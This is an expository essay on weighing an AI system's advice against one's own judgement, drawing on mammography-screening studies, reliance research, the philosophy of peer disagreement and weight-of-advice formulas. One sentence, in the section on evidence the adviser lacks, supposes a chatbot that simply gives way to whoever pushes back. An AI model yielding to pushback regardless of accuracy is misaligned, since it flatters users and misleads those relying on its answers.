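# Weighing an AI system's views without being misled by one's own biases

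## The two ways to go wrong with an AI system's advice

People who ask an AI system for a diagnosis, a forecast or an opinion sometimes get an answer that differs from their own, and must then decide whether to change their mind. Radiologists at 12 German breast-screening sites have faced this decision many times. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software there works. A radiologist first reads a woman's X-ray images and gives a verdict. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the images as highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist must then accept or reject the alert.

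Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a breast cancer diagnosis and 873 did not. A second radiologist also reads every examination and might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Screening also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. A radiologist who always agreed with the software would have misjudged some of these women, and so would one who always ignored it.

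When she chooses, she doesn't know the right answer. She has to rely on her judgement of the images, the software and herself, and that judgement may be biased. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that pushes a person's answers in one direction. Averaging many answers reduces random error, which scatters them in both directions, but it does not remove a bias. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the early 1970s. Von Felten (2025) explains in *Beyond Isolation* that many biases come from mental shortcuts, which people need because their attention and time are limited, and which often work well enough.

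*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses breast cancer screening to explain base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and negative for 90% of those who do not. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer get a positive result, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. So only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 7.5%. Some physicians, when asked for this probability, answer 80%. Averaging their answers would not help, because they all err upwards.

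### Why an AI system's mistakes differ from a person's

Calling such a system a "machine mind" assumes nothing about whether it is conscious. Weighing its advice requires only that the system produces answers, that these can be right or wrong, and that its mistakes have their own pattern.

An AI system's errors follow a different pattern from a person's because they have different causes. Gaps or imbalances in the data it learns from lead to errors in its output. If developers train a diagnostic tool on records from a dengue fever outbreak, it will later diagnose dengue too often. Von Felten and colleagues gave 46 people a tool with this flaw and found that the flaw made it harder for them to judge when to rely on the tool. The tool's bias and the users' base rate neglect also reinforced each other, though a single online study this small is weak evidence.

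Different mistakes are what make a second opinion worth having, since an adviser with exactly one's own blind spots would add nothing. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares software with radiologists on 454 women who had survived one breast cancer and developed another in the opposite breast. On the mammograms both found 205 of the new cancers and both missed 145. The software alone found 66, the radiologists alone 38. Someone who knew whom to believe in every case would have found 309, against 271 for the software and 243 for the radiologists. (All 454 women had cancer, so the comparison leaves out the cost of false alarms.)

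The same difference makes the advice hard to judge. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines 26 cancers that AI and human readers had disagreed on. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. A radiologist could easily mistake an alert about a 2 cm tumour for a false alarm, because she would expect to have noticed one that large.

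AI systems can also be very confident when they are wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which AI systems played alongside human experts. One system heard the first words of a question, about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and answered "Willy Wonka" with a stated confidence of 90%. The right answer was Christ. Its human teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. People judge a colleague partly by which questions he gets wrong, which works tolerably well as long as they find the same questions hard themselves. It works poorly for a system that can solve graduate-level science problems and then miscount the objects in a photograph.

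A broad survey of the evidence and a study of a single mammography system, both from 2026, show how uneven AI systems' abilities are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on a wide range of standardised tests, and that in some simulated settings they diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians. The systems still invented references, and they did much worse on languages and cultures with little presence online. In one evaluation, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. A trial run at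 12 sites then revealed a shift in the data, and the system's alarm threshold had to be reset.

### Four outcomes of a disagreement

If a question has two possible answers and the person and the system give different ones, one of them must be right. The person can switch to the system's answer or keep their own, and either choice can be right or wrong, which makes four outcomes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the now common way of measuring reliance, which is based on these outcomes.

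| | The person switches | The person stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is right | Rightly switching | Wrongly staying (under-reliance) |
| The system is wrong | Wrongly switching (over-reliance) | Rightly staying |

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partially, so researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

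The same people doing the same job can make both errors. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers in the British health service settled 8,732 contested cases. They overruled the AI tool on many women it had wrongly flagged for recall, but also on some whose cancer was found later, between screening rounds or at the next one. Telling the readers to trust the tool more in every case would have reduced the number of missed cancers but increased the number of unnecessary recalls.

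To count the outcomes, researchers need the person's answer from both before and after the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have given the same answer without it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used Schemmer's method and ten mainly used the final answer. Under the older, final-answer method, a person who was wrong alone, received the same wrong answer as advice and kept it counts as over-relying. Rates of over-reliance from the two groups of experiments are therefore not comparable.

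A deeper disagreement is about what "appropriate" means. Raees and Papangelis hold that a person who accepts everything a highly accurate system puts out is merely complying, no matter how many answers are right. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier view from research on automation that if a machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, always relying on the machine is appropriate. The disagreement is partly verbal, since one side asks whether the person can tell good advice from bad and the other asks how many answers end up right. A person who wants right answers has to put accuracy first. A single instance of over-reliance therefore does not prove bad judgement, because even the best available policy will sometimes lead a person to accept a wrong answer.

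### What it takes to beat blind following

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI system gets 85 right, and both are right on 60. They disagree on 35 questions, of which the person gets 10 right and the system gets 25 right. Both get the remaining 5 wrong.

| Policy | Right answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore the system | 70 |
| Toss a coin at every disagreement | 77.5 on average |
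| Always follow the system | 85 |
| Side with the right party every time | 95 |

The 5 shared mistakes are out of reach, because person and system agree on them and there is nothing to choose between.

A person who judges each disagreement on its merits will score 60 plus the number of disagreements in which they side with the right party. To beat 85, they must side with the right party in more than 25 of the 35, or better than 71%. Compared with always following the system, each override gains them a point if they are right and loses them one if they are wrong, so overriding raises their score only if they are right in more than half of the cases in which they do it. But they are right in just 10 of the 35 disagreements, or 29%, so they need some sign that picks out those ten. The feeling of being right is not enough by itself, since a bias can produce it as readily as knowledge can.

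Whether such a sign exists depends on the system's errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors have no pattern a person could detect, the person should always follow whichever of the two is better on average, their own judgement or the system's. Case-by-case judgement makes sense only if at least some errors are systematic, so that a person can learn where to expect them.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment suggests how hard this is. They asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with an AI system's verdict. When the verdict came without an explanation, people who had been wrong switched to correct advice in 30% of cases, and people who had been right switched to wrong advice in 28%. They were reluctant to switch, and on average they showed almost no ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues read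 the results more favourably, taking the 72% of cases in which people kept a right answer as a sign that they could often recognise wrong advice. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the switching rates differed somewhat more, at 39% for correct advice and 31% for wrong advice.

With the rates of 30% and 72%, the person in the 100-question example would get about 75 right. That is better than ignoring the system, but worse than tossing a coin to choose between their own answer and the system's, and ten fewer than always following the system. In the experiment itself, reluctance to follow the system reduced people's accuracy much less, because the researchers had picked reviews on which the system was right only half the time.

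*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar rate of catching wrong answers. Participants successfully overrode incorrect AI advice about 40% of the time, and explanations made no measurable difference to that rate. In the 100-question example, the system makes 15 mistakes, and the person's own answer is right on ten of them. Someone who caught four of those ten would outscore the system only if they wrongly overrode it on no more than three of the 25 questions where it alone is right.

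Teams can reach the threshold. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then settled on a final one. The humans alone were right on 42.8% of questions, and an AI teammate picked at random was right on 59.4%. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% a team would have got by always choosing the better of its two AI answers. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take up a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right.

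Selection was easier for these players than in the yes-or-no example, for several reasons. They were experienced, and the organisers had asked for questions on which humans and AI systems would have different strengths. In about half of the cases, the humans had no answer of their own or little confidence in it, so they gave up little by choosing an AI system's answer. A player may also recognise a correct quiz answer on seeing it, which isn't possible with a bare "yes". The players improved with practice too. Over the rounds, the share of cases in which they picked the right answer when their two AI teammates disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

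Blind following can also fail, because the figure of 85 is an average and a system can score far below it on a particular kind of question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 questions that researchers passed to humans because the AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was right on 46 of them, so a person who always followed it would have scored 38%. Participants who saw the model's output still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

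## When disagreement with an AI system should change one's mind

Most of the philosophy of disagreement concerns two people, and it starts with epistemic peers, who have the same evidence on a question and are equally good at judging it. An AI system is seldom anyone's peer, since it usually judges a given question better or worse than the person does. But the case of peers is simpler, and the arguments about unequal parties build on it.

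### Disagreement between equals

Five friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. One of them works out in his head that each owes $43, but another gets $45. The two have done such sums many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired tonight or has drunk more wine. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) argues that the first friend should now think $45 about as likely as $43. At least one of them has made a mistake, and the disagreement is as much evidence against him as against her, so he shouldn't favor $43 just because it is his own answer. The view that disagreement with an equal should lower one's confidence is called conciliationism.

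The friend might object that he can see his own calculation and that it looks correct. Christensen replies that before doing the sum, the friend would have said that if they disagreed, both were equally likely to be wrong. He also knew then that his own calculation would look convincing to him, so he learns nothing new about who is right when it does.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same position with an example about horse races. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of races and never learn the official results. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident that he was right in each disagreement, then after many disagreements he could conclude that he was the better judge without having checked any results. Elga calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd. People can do the same with a chatbot if they settle every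 dispute in their own favour and then count those disputes as the chatbot's mistakes, without checking who was right.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, denies that equals who disagree should always meet halfway. In one example, two people study the same evidence, and the first becomes 80% confident of a hypothesis while the second becomes 20% confident. Meeting halfway would put both at 50%. But if the evidence in fact supports 20%, the second person read it correctly and the first badly overrated it, and Kelly finds it implausible that both must move equally far. If they must, what they should believe depends only on their initial opinions and not on the evidence itself. In another example, the evidence supports 30%, but the two people believe 70% and 90%. They meet at 80%, which Kelly thinks is too easy a way to arrive at a rational belief.

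Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, answers that conciliationism covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact that the other person disagrees. People who misread the rest of the evidence and then compromise have responded properly to the disagreement, but their misreading still counts against what they end up believing.

Kelly's account is also hard to apply, because how far a person should revise their view depends on whether they reasoned well, and people on both sides of a dispute usually think they did. Perhaps the person who read the evidence correctly should revise their view less. But neither side can use that fact without already knowing who that person is, and a biased person will confidently misapply it. Defenders of Kelly can reply that a standard may be correct even if people find it hard to follow. That is fair, but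 someone deciding whether to believe an AI system needs a standard they can follow.

### Judging an adviser without using the disputed reasoning

The first friend could also reason, "The answer is $43. She says $45, so she is wrong this time, however reliable she usually is, and I can ignore her." Anyone could dismiss any number of experts that way. Christensen's independence principle rules it out. When people decide whether to change a belief because someone disagrees, they should judge how far to trust that person without relying on the reasoning behind their own belief.

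The principle sometimes allows people to keep their original view. Suppose the second friend says that each of them owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend can safely disregard this, because comparing a share with the total is a far more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't made it. Or suppose he has done the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and she still reports $45. Two people who were both that careful would almost never disagree, so one of them is probably joking, drunk or not really paying attention. He can rule these out more easily for himself than for her, so he has reason to keep his answer.

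In both cases he relies on facts about his reasoning, such as how he checked it, not on the result. Christensen points out that he could have said all this before he saw the bill. So a reason for discounting an adviser is independent if one could have stated it before working on the question.

The feeling of having spotted a mistake is less reliable than one would expect. Christensen describes a student taking a multiple-choice exam with trick questions. The student first thinks the answer is C, then notices a trap and chooses A, while a friend who is generally just as good picks C. If students who believe they have spotted a trap are usually right, he may stick with A. But suppose the exam also has just as many questions whose correct answer looks like a trap, and the friend has been right in half of such disputes. Then he can't dismiss her answer, even though his reasoning about the question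 is the same, because the feeling of having spotted a trap has been right less often. Likewise, a user who thinks "I can see where the chatbot went wrong" needs to know how often that feeling has been right in similar disagreements.

Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, extends the principle to bias and other sources of error. In one example, an assessor finds a woman's qualifications slightly weaker than a man's, but knows of strong evidence that people undervalue women's CVs. In another, a junior doctor works out a dose after 27 hours without sleep. The doctor can't dismiss the worry about fatigue by noting that the patient's chart supports the dose, because he was just as tired when he read the chart. Rechecking may catch a slip, but it helps much less against a bias, which will push the second reading in the same direction as the first.

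According to Christensen, the doctor should become less confident even if he has the dose right. Kelly and some others disagree, and much of the debate depends on who is right. *More Hope for Conciliationism* leaves open whether evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's beliefs about the subject at all, but argues that if it should, conciliationism likely follows. For practical purposes, Christensen has the better case. A hospital whose tired doctors all ignored their tiredness would give more wrong doses than one whose tired doctors asked a colleague, and no doctor can tell by introspection whether he is one of those who got the dose right despite being tired.

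### A system that is right more often than the person

Elga's version of conciliationism also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself. On this view, a person who learns of a disagreement should be as confident of being right as they would have been had they considered the possibility of such a disagreement beforehand. This means setting aside their detailed reasoning about the question, but they may take into account the circumstances, for instance that they were tired or that the adviser does badly on questions of this type.

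The rule gives a definite answer when applied to specific numbers. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two answers that are equally likely at the outset. The person is right 70% of the time and the system 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Multiplying the rates gives the probability of each of the four possible cases.

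| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 63% | 7% |
| Person wrong | 27% | 3% |

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI system does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the person is right in 7% of cases, and only the system is right in 27%, so they disagree in 34%. The system is right in 27 of those 34, or about 79%. A person who was 70% confident of their answer should therefore drop to about 21% on hearing that the system disagrees, and switch to its answer.

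Now suppose the person wrongly believes that they are right 95% of the time. They calculate that the system alone is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of cases, and that they alone are right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. When they disagree, they therefore give the system a 4.5/14, or about 32%, chance of being right, and reject its advice. Their only error is overestimating their own accuracy, since their arithmetic and their 90% figure for the system are both correct. Anyone who believes they are more than 90% accurate will keep their own answer at every disagreement. If they are really 70% accurate, they will get 70 out of 100 questions right, when following the system would have given them 90.

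The person could have arrived at the 95% figure in two ways. They may have based it on how certain they feel about this particular question, which violates the independence principle because that feeling comes from the reasoning in dispute. Or they may overrate themselves in general, in which case the figure satisfies the principle but is still biased. Only scored answers to past questions would correct that bias.

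Errors are rarely quite independent, but that matters less than one might fear. If person and system are both wrong on 5% of questions instead of 3%, they disagree on 30% and the system is right in 25 of those 30 cases, or 83%. If they are never wrong together, they disagree on 40% and the system is right in 30 of the 40. So with accuracies of 70% and 90%, the better party wins at least three quarters of the disagreements, whatever the overlap. The 90% itself is the more delicate assumption. It has to hold for questions like the one at hand, and the accuracy of AI systems can fall sharply from one kind of question to the next. (Where the answers are numbers, a person can also move part of the way, using weights that reflect how accurate each party is.)

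### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

An epistemic authority is a person or system in a substantially better position than oneself to get the truth in some domain. Philosophers disagree about whether software can be one. On some accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Rico Hauswald defends a functional account, on which an authority only needs to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and he argues that some AI systems qualify. Lange (2025) agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. It seems clear to Lange that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against any account that requires beliefs. Someone who holds such an account is unlikely to accept that argument. But the functional account is the relevant one for deciding whether to follow advice, because the 79% figure depends only on how often the system is right.

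If an AI system is an authority, its user still has to decide how to treat their own reasons. For human authorities, Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that the authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them. As Lange presents it, the case for preemption rests on a track-record argument. If an authority reliably does better than I do, my best route to the truth is to believe what it believes, because mixing in my own judgement can only pull me away from the better answer some of the time.

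The example largely supports this. Always adopting the system's answer gives 90 right answers out of 100, while tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 80.

Still, a person who discards their own reasons loses information about how sure to be. The person and the system agree in 66 of every 100 cases, and they are right in 63 of those, or about 95%. When they disagree, the system is right 79% of the time. A person who had thrown out their own answer would be 90% confident in both situations. This would not change which answers they pick, but a patient deciding on an operation may want to know whether the risk of a wrong diagnosis is one in twenty or one in five.

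The other loss concerns questions on which the person really is better than the system. Suppose the system gets 90% of every type of question right, and 20 of the 100 questions are of a type that the person gets right 95% of the time. If the person overrode the system on only those 20, they would average 91 right answers, one more than by always accepting the system's answers. If they mistakenly treated all 100 questions as that type, they would get 70, which is 20 fewer than the system.

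Lange himself raises older objections to preemption, which he thinks AI makes worse. Authorities are fallible and can lack information that a layperson has. Users may wrongly assume that an opaque system with a good record has already taken their reasons into account. Preemption can also trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Lange fears that AI systems which shape what people read will make this trap harder to notice, because they show no hesitation or self-doubt. That description is too strong for chatbots that state how confident they are, though the 90% chance that the quiz system gave "Willy Wonka" did not help its teammates. Finally, a doctor who adopts a diagnosis without knowing which features the software weighed gives up her own reasons without getting any to replace them.

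A preemptionist can reply that mistaking an unreliable system for an authority doesn't show that people shouldn't defer to a real one. The objection about missing information is harder to answer, since even an excellent adviser can lack a decisive fact.

Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, on which users weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons. (Kelly uses the same name for his view about equals.) He spells it out as a rule. The user defers to the system by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

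- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors in the system.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and their own reasons don't affect their conclusion. In the 70/90 example, the rule would have the user adopt the system's answer but doesn't specify whether to be 79% or 90% confident of it. The rule differs from preemption mainly in its list of exceptions. Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the standard for an authority, and names narrow, clinically validated tools for medical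 imaging as among the closest.

He also argues that the rule keeps experts in practice, because they must watch for the conditions, and that it justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy. Both benefits depend on people recognising the conditions correctly.

### Whether a biased person can apply the conditions

Someone with good grounds for overriding an AI system and someone who is biased would both sincerely say, "I have evidence it missed."

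Elga offers a partial remedy. A weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but she doesn't know that I have been seeding the clouds. I should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or return to my earlier belief. Evidence the adviser lacks is therefore a reason to update her verdict, which is usually better than discarding it. With a chatbot, one can often do this directly by supplying the missing fact and asking again, as Lange suggests. If the answer stays the same, the fact may have mattered less than the user thought. The test is worthless, however, if the system simply gives way to whoever pushes back. A radiologist can't add facts to screening software that takes in only images, so she has to estimate their effect herself.

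Overturning the system's verdict also takes stronger evidence than it seems to. In the 70/90 example, knowing a relevant fact that the system lacks would justify overturning the verdict only if that fact raised the person's own accuracy on the question from 70% to above 90%.

The independence principle helps separate real cases from imagined ones. Christensen distinguishes the fact that one has certain evidence from one's reading of what it shows. Suppose a radiologist has a woman's earlier mammograms and the software has only the new ones. She could have stated this difference before forming any opinion, so it is an independent reason to give the software's verdict less weight. If she says the software missed how harmless a shadow looks, she is relying on her reading of an image they both have, and that reading is in dispute.

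Lord (2014), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, rejects this distinction, arguing that anyone who may cite the fact that they have more evidence may also cite the evidence itself. Christensen responds with an example of two weather forecasters who have the same data and equally good records, but only one of them predicts rain. If citing the evidence were enough, she could dismiss the other forecaster by pointing to the data again, and she could do so just as easily when she was wrong. The response is convincing, and it matters for Lange's rule because, without the distinction, anyone who finds their own argument persuasive could claim to have novel evidence.

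Bias can also affect how people apply the other conditions. People who distrust a system will find recurring errors in it, especially if they count every unresolved dispute as an error. They can produce a conflicting authority by asking one chatbot after another until one gives a different answer. Domain mismatch is the hardest condition to abuse, because the developers of a well-tested tool will have recorded what they tested it on before the user asked anything. But someone still has to decide whether the present case fits that description, and people are tempted to call their case unusual when they dislike the answer.

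Even if every reason a person gives is independent, they may look for reasons only when they dislike the system's answer. They would then apply Lange's conditions correctly each time but still reject too much of the advice they dislike and accept too much of the rest. To avoid this, they would have to check the conditions before seeing the answer, or check them just as carefully when they like it.

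A biased person can apply Lange's rule, but the rule won't correct the bias by itself. It would help to treat an override like the exam student's feeling of having spotted a trap. Someone who has overruled a system thirty times because it seemed to have missed something can count how many of those times they were right. If they were right less than half the time, overruling the system for that reason has left them with fewer right answers, however good the reason sounded each time.

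### Systems that give no reasons

Many AI systems produce answers that nobody can fully explain. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold, in Lange's summary, that trust in such a system depends on whether its outputs are reliable and does not require transparency. The 70/90 calculation supports their view because it uses no information about how the system reaches its answers. Kelly makes a similar point using the example of two thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past. If one reads 68 degrees and the other 72, their owners should give the readings equal weight, and they can do so without understanding how a thermometer works.

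Opacity makes Lange's conditions harder to apply. If a system gives no reasons, a user often can't tell whether it has already taken their evidence into account or whether it has treated an unusual case as a normal one. A system that is 90% accurate on average may be 99% accurate on ordinary cases and far less accurate on rare ones, and users might be able to tell from its reasons which kind of case they have.

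Explanations helped people only slightly in the hotel-review experiment, and not measurably in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. On this evidence, a well-tested system that gives no reasons deserves more trust than a poorly tested one that gives fluent explanations. But the doctor who defers to the well-tested system still doesn't understand the diagnosis, and she may need to when she talks to the patient or when the next case differs slightly.

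### Moral and philosophical questions

The calculation requires a figure for how often the system is right. Nobody can supply one for a question such as whether abortion is wrong, because there is no agreed set of answers to score the system against. Researchers can measure how often a system's moral verdicts match those of a group of people, but a match is evidence of accuracy only if the group is right.

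Philosophers of disagreement discussed this problem before anyone applied it to chatbots. A standard worry about Elga's view is that it would require people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial issue, since intelligent, well-informed people disagree about all of them. As part of his answer, Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected moral, religious and factual questions. He suggests that if Ann sets aside everything in dispute, she has no definite opinion left about how likely Beth is to be right. Christensen doubts this, since Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to revise one's view weakens gradually as the disagreement widens, because there is less left to judge the other person by.

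Whether disagreement should change someone's mind depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. One possible rule is that people must revise their beliefs unless they have independent reason to think themselves more reliable than the other party. Christensen rejects this rule because people would have to give way to a man in a tinfoil hat who disputes almost everything they believe, since they would have hardly any undisputed ground on which to base such a reason. Christensen prefers a rule that people should move towards the other party only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think that party equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly.

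A chatbot that disagrees with someone about euthanasia meets the first half of that standard fairly well, because it can present more of the arguments than most people know. There is much less evidence that it weighs them correctly. Its disagreement should therefore carry some weight, but far less than a disagreement about a mammogram from a tool with a good record.

How developers build AI systems is a further reason for caution. People who label examples for a system to learn from often disagree, for instance about whether a post is hateful. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how developers commonly settle such disputes by majority vote or averaging, which removes or dilutes minority views. The outvoted labellers may be the ones who know most about the matter. This has led to models that too often label posts in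 African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. A system's answer to a question of value may therefore reflect the most common opinion among the labellers, and a user cannot tell from the answer how divided they were.

None of this permits someone to dismiss a system's moral view because it conflicts with their own. That would break the independence principle, and political passion, one of Christensen's examples, distorts people's reasoning on such topics. It also helps to separate the factual parts of a moral question from the rest. Whether the death penalty deters crime is a factual matter, so evidence and expertise count in the usual way, even if they don't on whether the state may execute anyone. A person can change their view of deterrence a lot without changing their view on whether execution is permissible.

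Other philosophical questions, including how to respond to disagreement, also lack scored results that could show who is right. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who accepts that equals deserve equal weight must become less confident of that view, because some of their equals reject it. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than it allows him to be. The objection is a real difficulty for the general theory, but it does little to justify ignoring a more accurate diagnostic tool, because the tool's scored results support following its advice whichever theory of disagreement is true.

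Some philosophers object to deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable adviser. Someone who believes an act is wrong only because an adviser told them so does not understand why it is wrong, and may be unable to recognise the same wrong in a slightly different case. The objection is to taking a verdict on trust, so it does not apply to someone who changes their mind because a chatbot's argument raised a consideration they had overlooked. But that person has to judge the argument themselves, and their biases will affect that judgement as they would any other.

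## How much weight people give to AI advice, and how much they should

When an AI system estimates a number, such as a sales forecast or the width of a tumour, a person can choose a value between that estimate and their own. This is often better than using either estimate alone, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists study this with an experiment that they call the judge-adviser system. A participant estimates a quantity, for instance the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Some experimenters pay a bonus for accuracy. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the participant closes:

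weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 400 km, sees advice of 600 km and settles on 460 km has moved 60 of the 200 km toward the advice, a weight of 0.3.

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals a person's first estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Researchers also usually record a weight of 0 for people who move away from the advice, which makes the average slightly too high.

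### The weight that minimises error

Suppose for now that neither party is biased, so their errors average out to zero. The error spread (the standard deviation of the errors) describes how large those errors typically are. Call it s_h for the human and s_a for the AI system, and let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. A person who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with an estimate whose squared error spread is

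(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

Raising w lets in less of the human's error and more of the system's. The sum is smallest at

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

If the person's spread is 10, the system's is 5 and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the system's answer is 100/125, or 0.8. The combined spread is then 4.5, slightly better than the system's 5, even though the person is only half as accurate. The table gives the combined spread for other weights and other advisers, again assuming that the person's spread is 10 and the errors are unrelated.

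| Weight on the advice | Adviser's spread is 5 | Adviser's spread is 10 | Adviser's spread is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore it) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 16.1 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

When the adviser is as accurate as the person, the best weight to give its estimate is 0.5, and a person who gives it 0.4 loses almost no accuracy. With the better adviser, a weight of 0.4 leaves the combined estimate with a spread of 6.3, while the best weight would reduce it to 4.5. Any weight below 0.6 on that adviser gives a less accurate result than simply adopting its estimate.

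Two people can give advice the same average weight and still differ in accuracy. Someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the better adviser's estimate has a typical error of 7.2. Someone who ignores the same adviser seven times in ten and adopts its estimate the other three times also moves 30% of the way on average, but their typical error is 8.8.

Correlation between the errors makes one's own estimate less useful. A person and a system may misjudge the same cases because they rely on the same misleading evidence, and averaging can't remove a mistake that both have made. When the correlation r reaches s_a/s_h, which is 0.5 in the example, the best weight on the system's estimate is 1 and the person's own estimate adds nothing, so preemption is exactly right if both are unbiased. Even with unrelated errors, preemption only raises the typical error from 4.5 to 5.

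Above that point the best weight exceeds 1. With r at 0.7 it is about 1.2, so the person should move past the advice, away from their own estimate, because both are probably wrong in the same direction and the person's estimate is probably further off. Few people know the correlation well enough to try this.

They may not know their own spread either. Someone who believes their errors are as small as the system's will choose a weight of 0.5 and end up with a spread of 5.6, which is worse than copying the system.

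### When the person or the system is biased

The formula also works for biased estimates if the goal is to minimize the average squared error. Let b_h and b_a be the amounts by which the human's and the system's estimates are too high on average. Then s_h² becomes s_h² + b_h², s_a² becomes s_a² + b_a², and r·s_h·s_a becomes r·s_h·s_a + b_h·b_a.

If the person's estimates are 10 too high on average and the system's are unbiased, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If the system's estimates are also 10 too high on average, the best weight returns to 0.8, but any mixture of the two will still be 10 too high on average. The person might also find their close agreement reassuring.

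Biases in opposite directions partly cancel. Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025), in *Effective but untrustworthy*, conclude from this that the most accurate system isn't always the most helpful one. In one of their simulations, a person's estimates centre on 60 when the truth is 50, and the person moves halfway towards the system's estimate. An accurate system brings them to 55, while a system whose estimates centre on 40 brings them to 50.

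A system biased in the opposite direction from a person can help them more than an unbiased one if they give accurate advice too little weight. For a person whose estimates have a spread of 10 and are on average 10 too high, giving the system a weight of 0.3 leads to a typical error of 10.0 if the system is unbiased and 8.2 if it is 10 too low. If the person chose the best weight for each system, the unbiased one would be better, with a typical error of 4.7 against 5.3.

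Shirasuna and colleagues also ran an experiment with 512 people, who judged whether dark tiles covered more than half of a grid that stood for a patient's cell. Most participants said "positive" too readily. On the difficult grids, those who saw an accurate system's verdicts were right 75.7% of the time. Accuracy was 73.8% with a system that leaned moderately towards "negative" and 51.3% with one that leaned strongly towards "positive".

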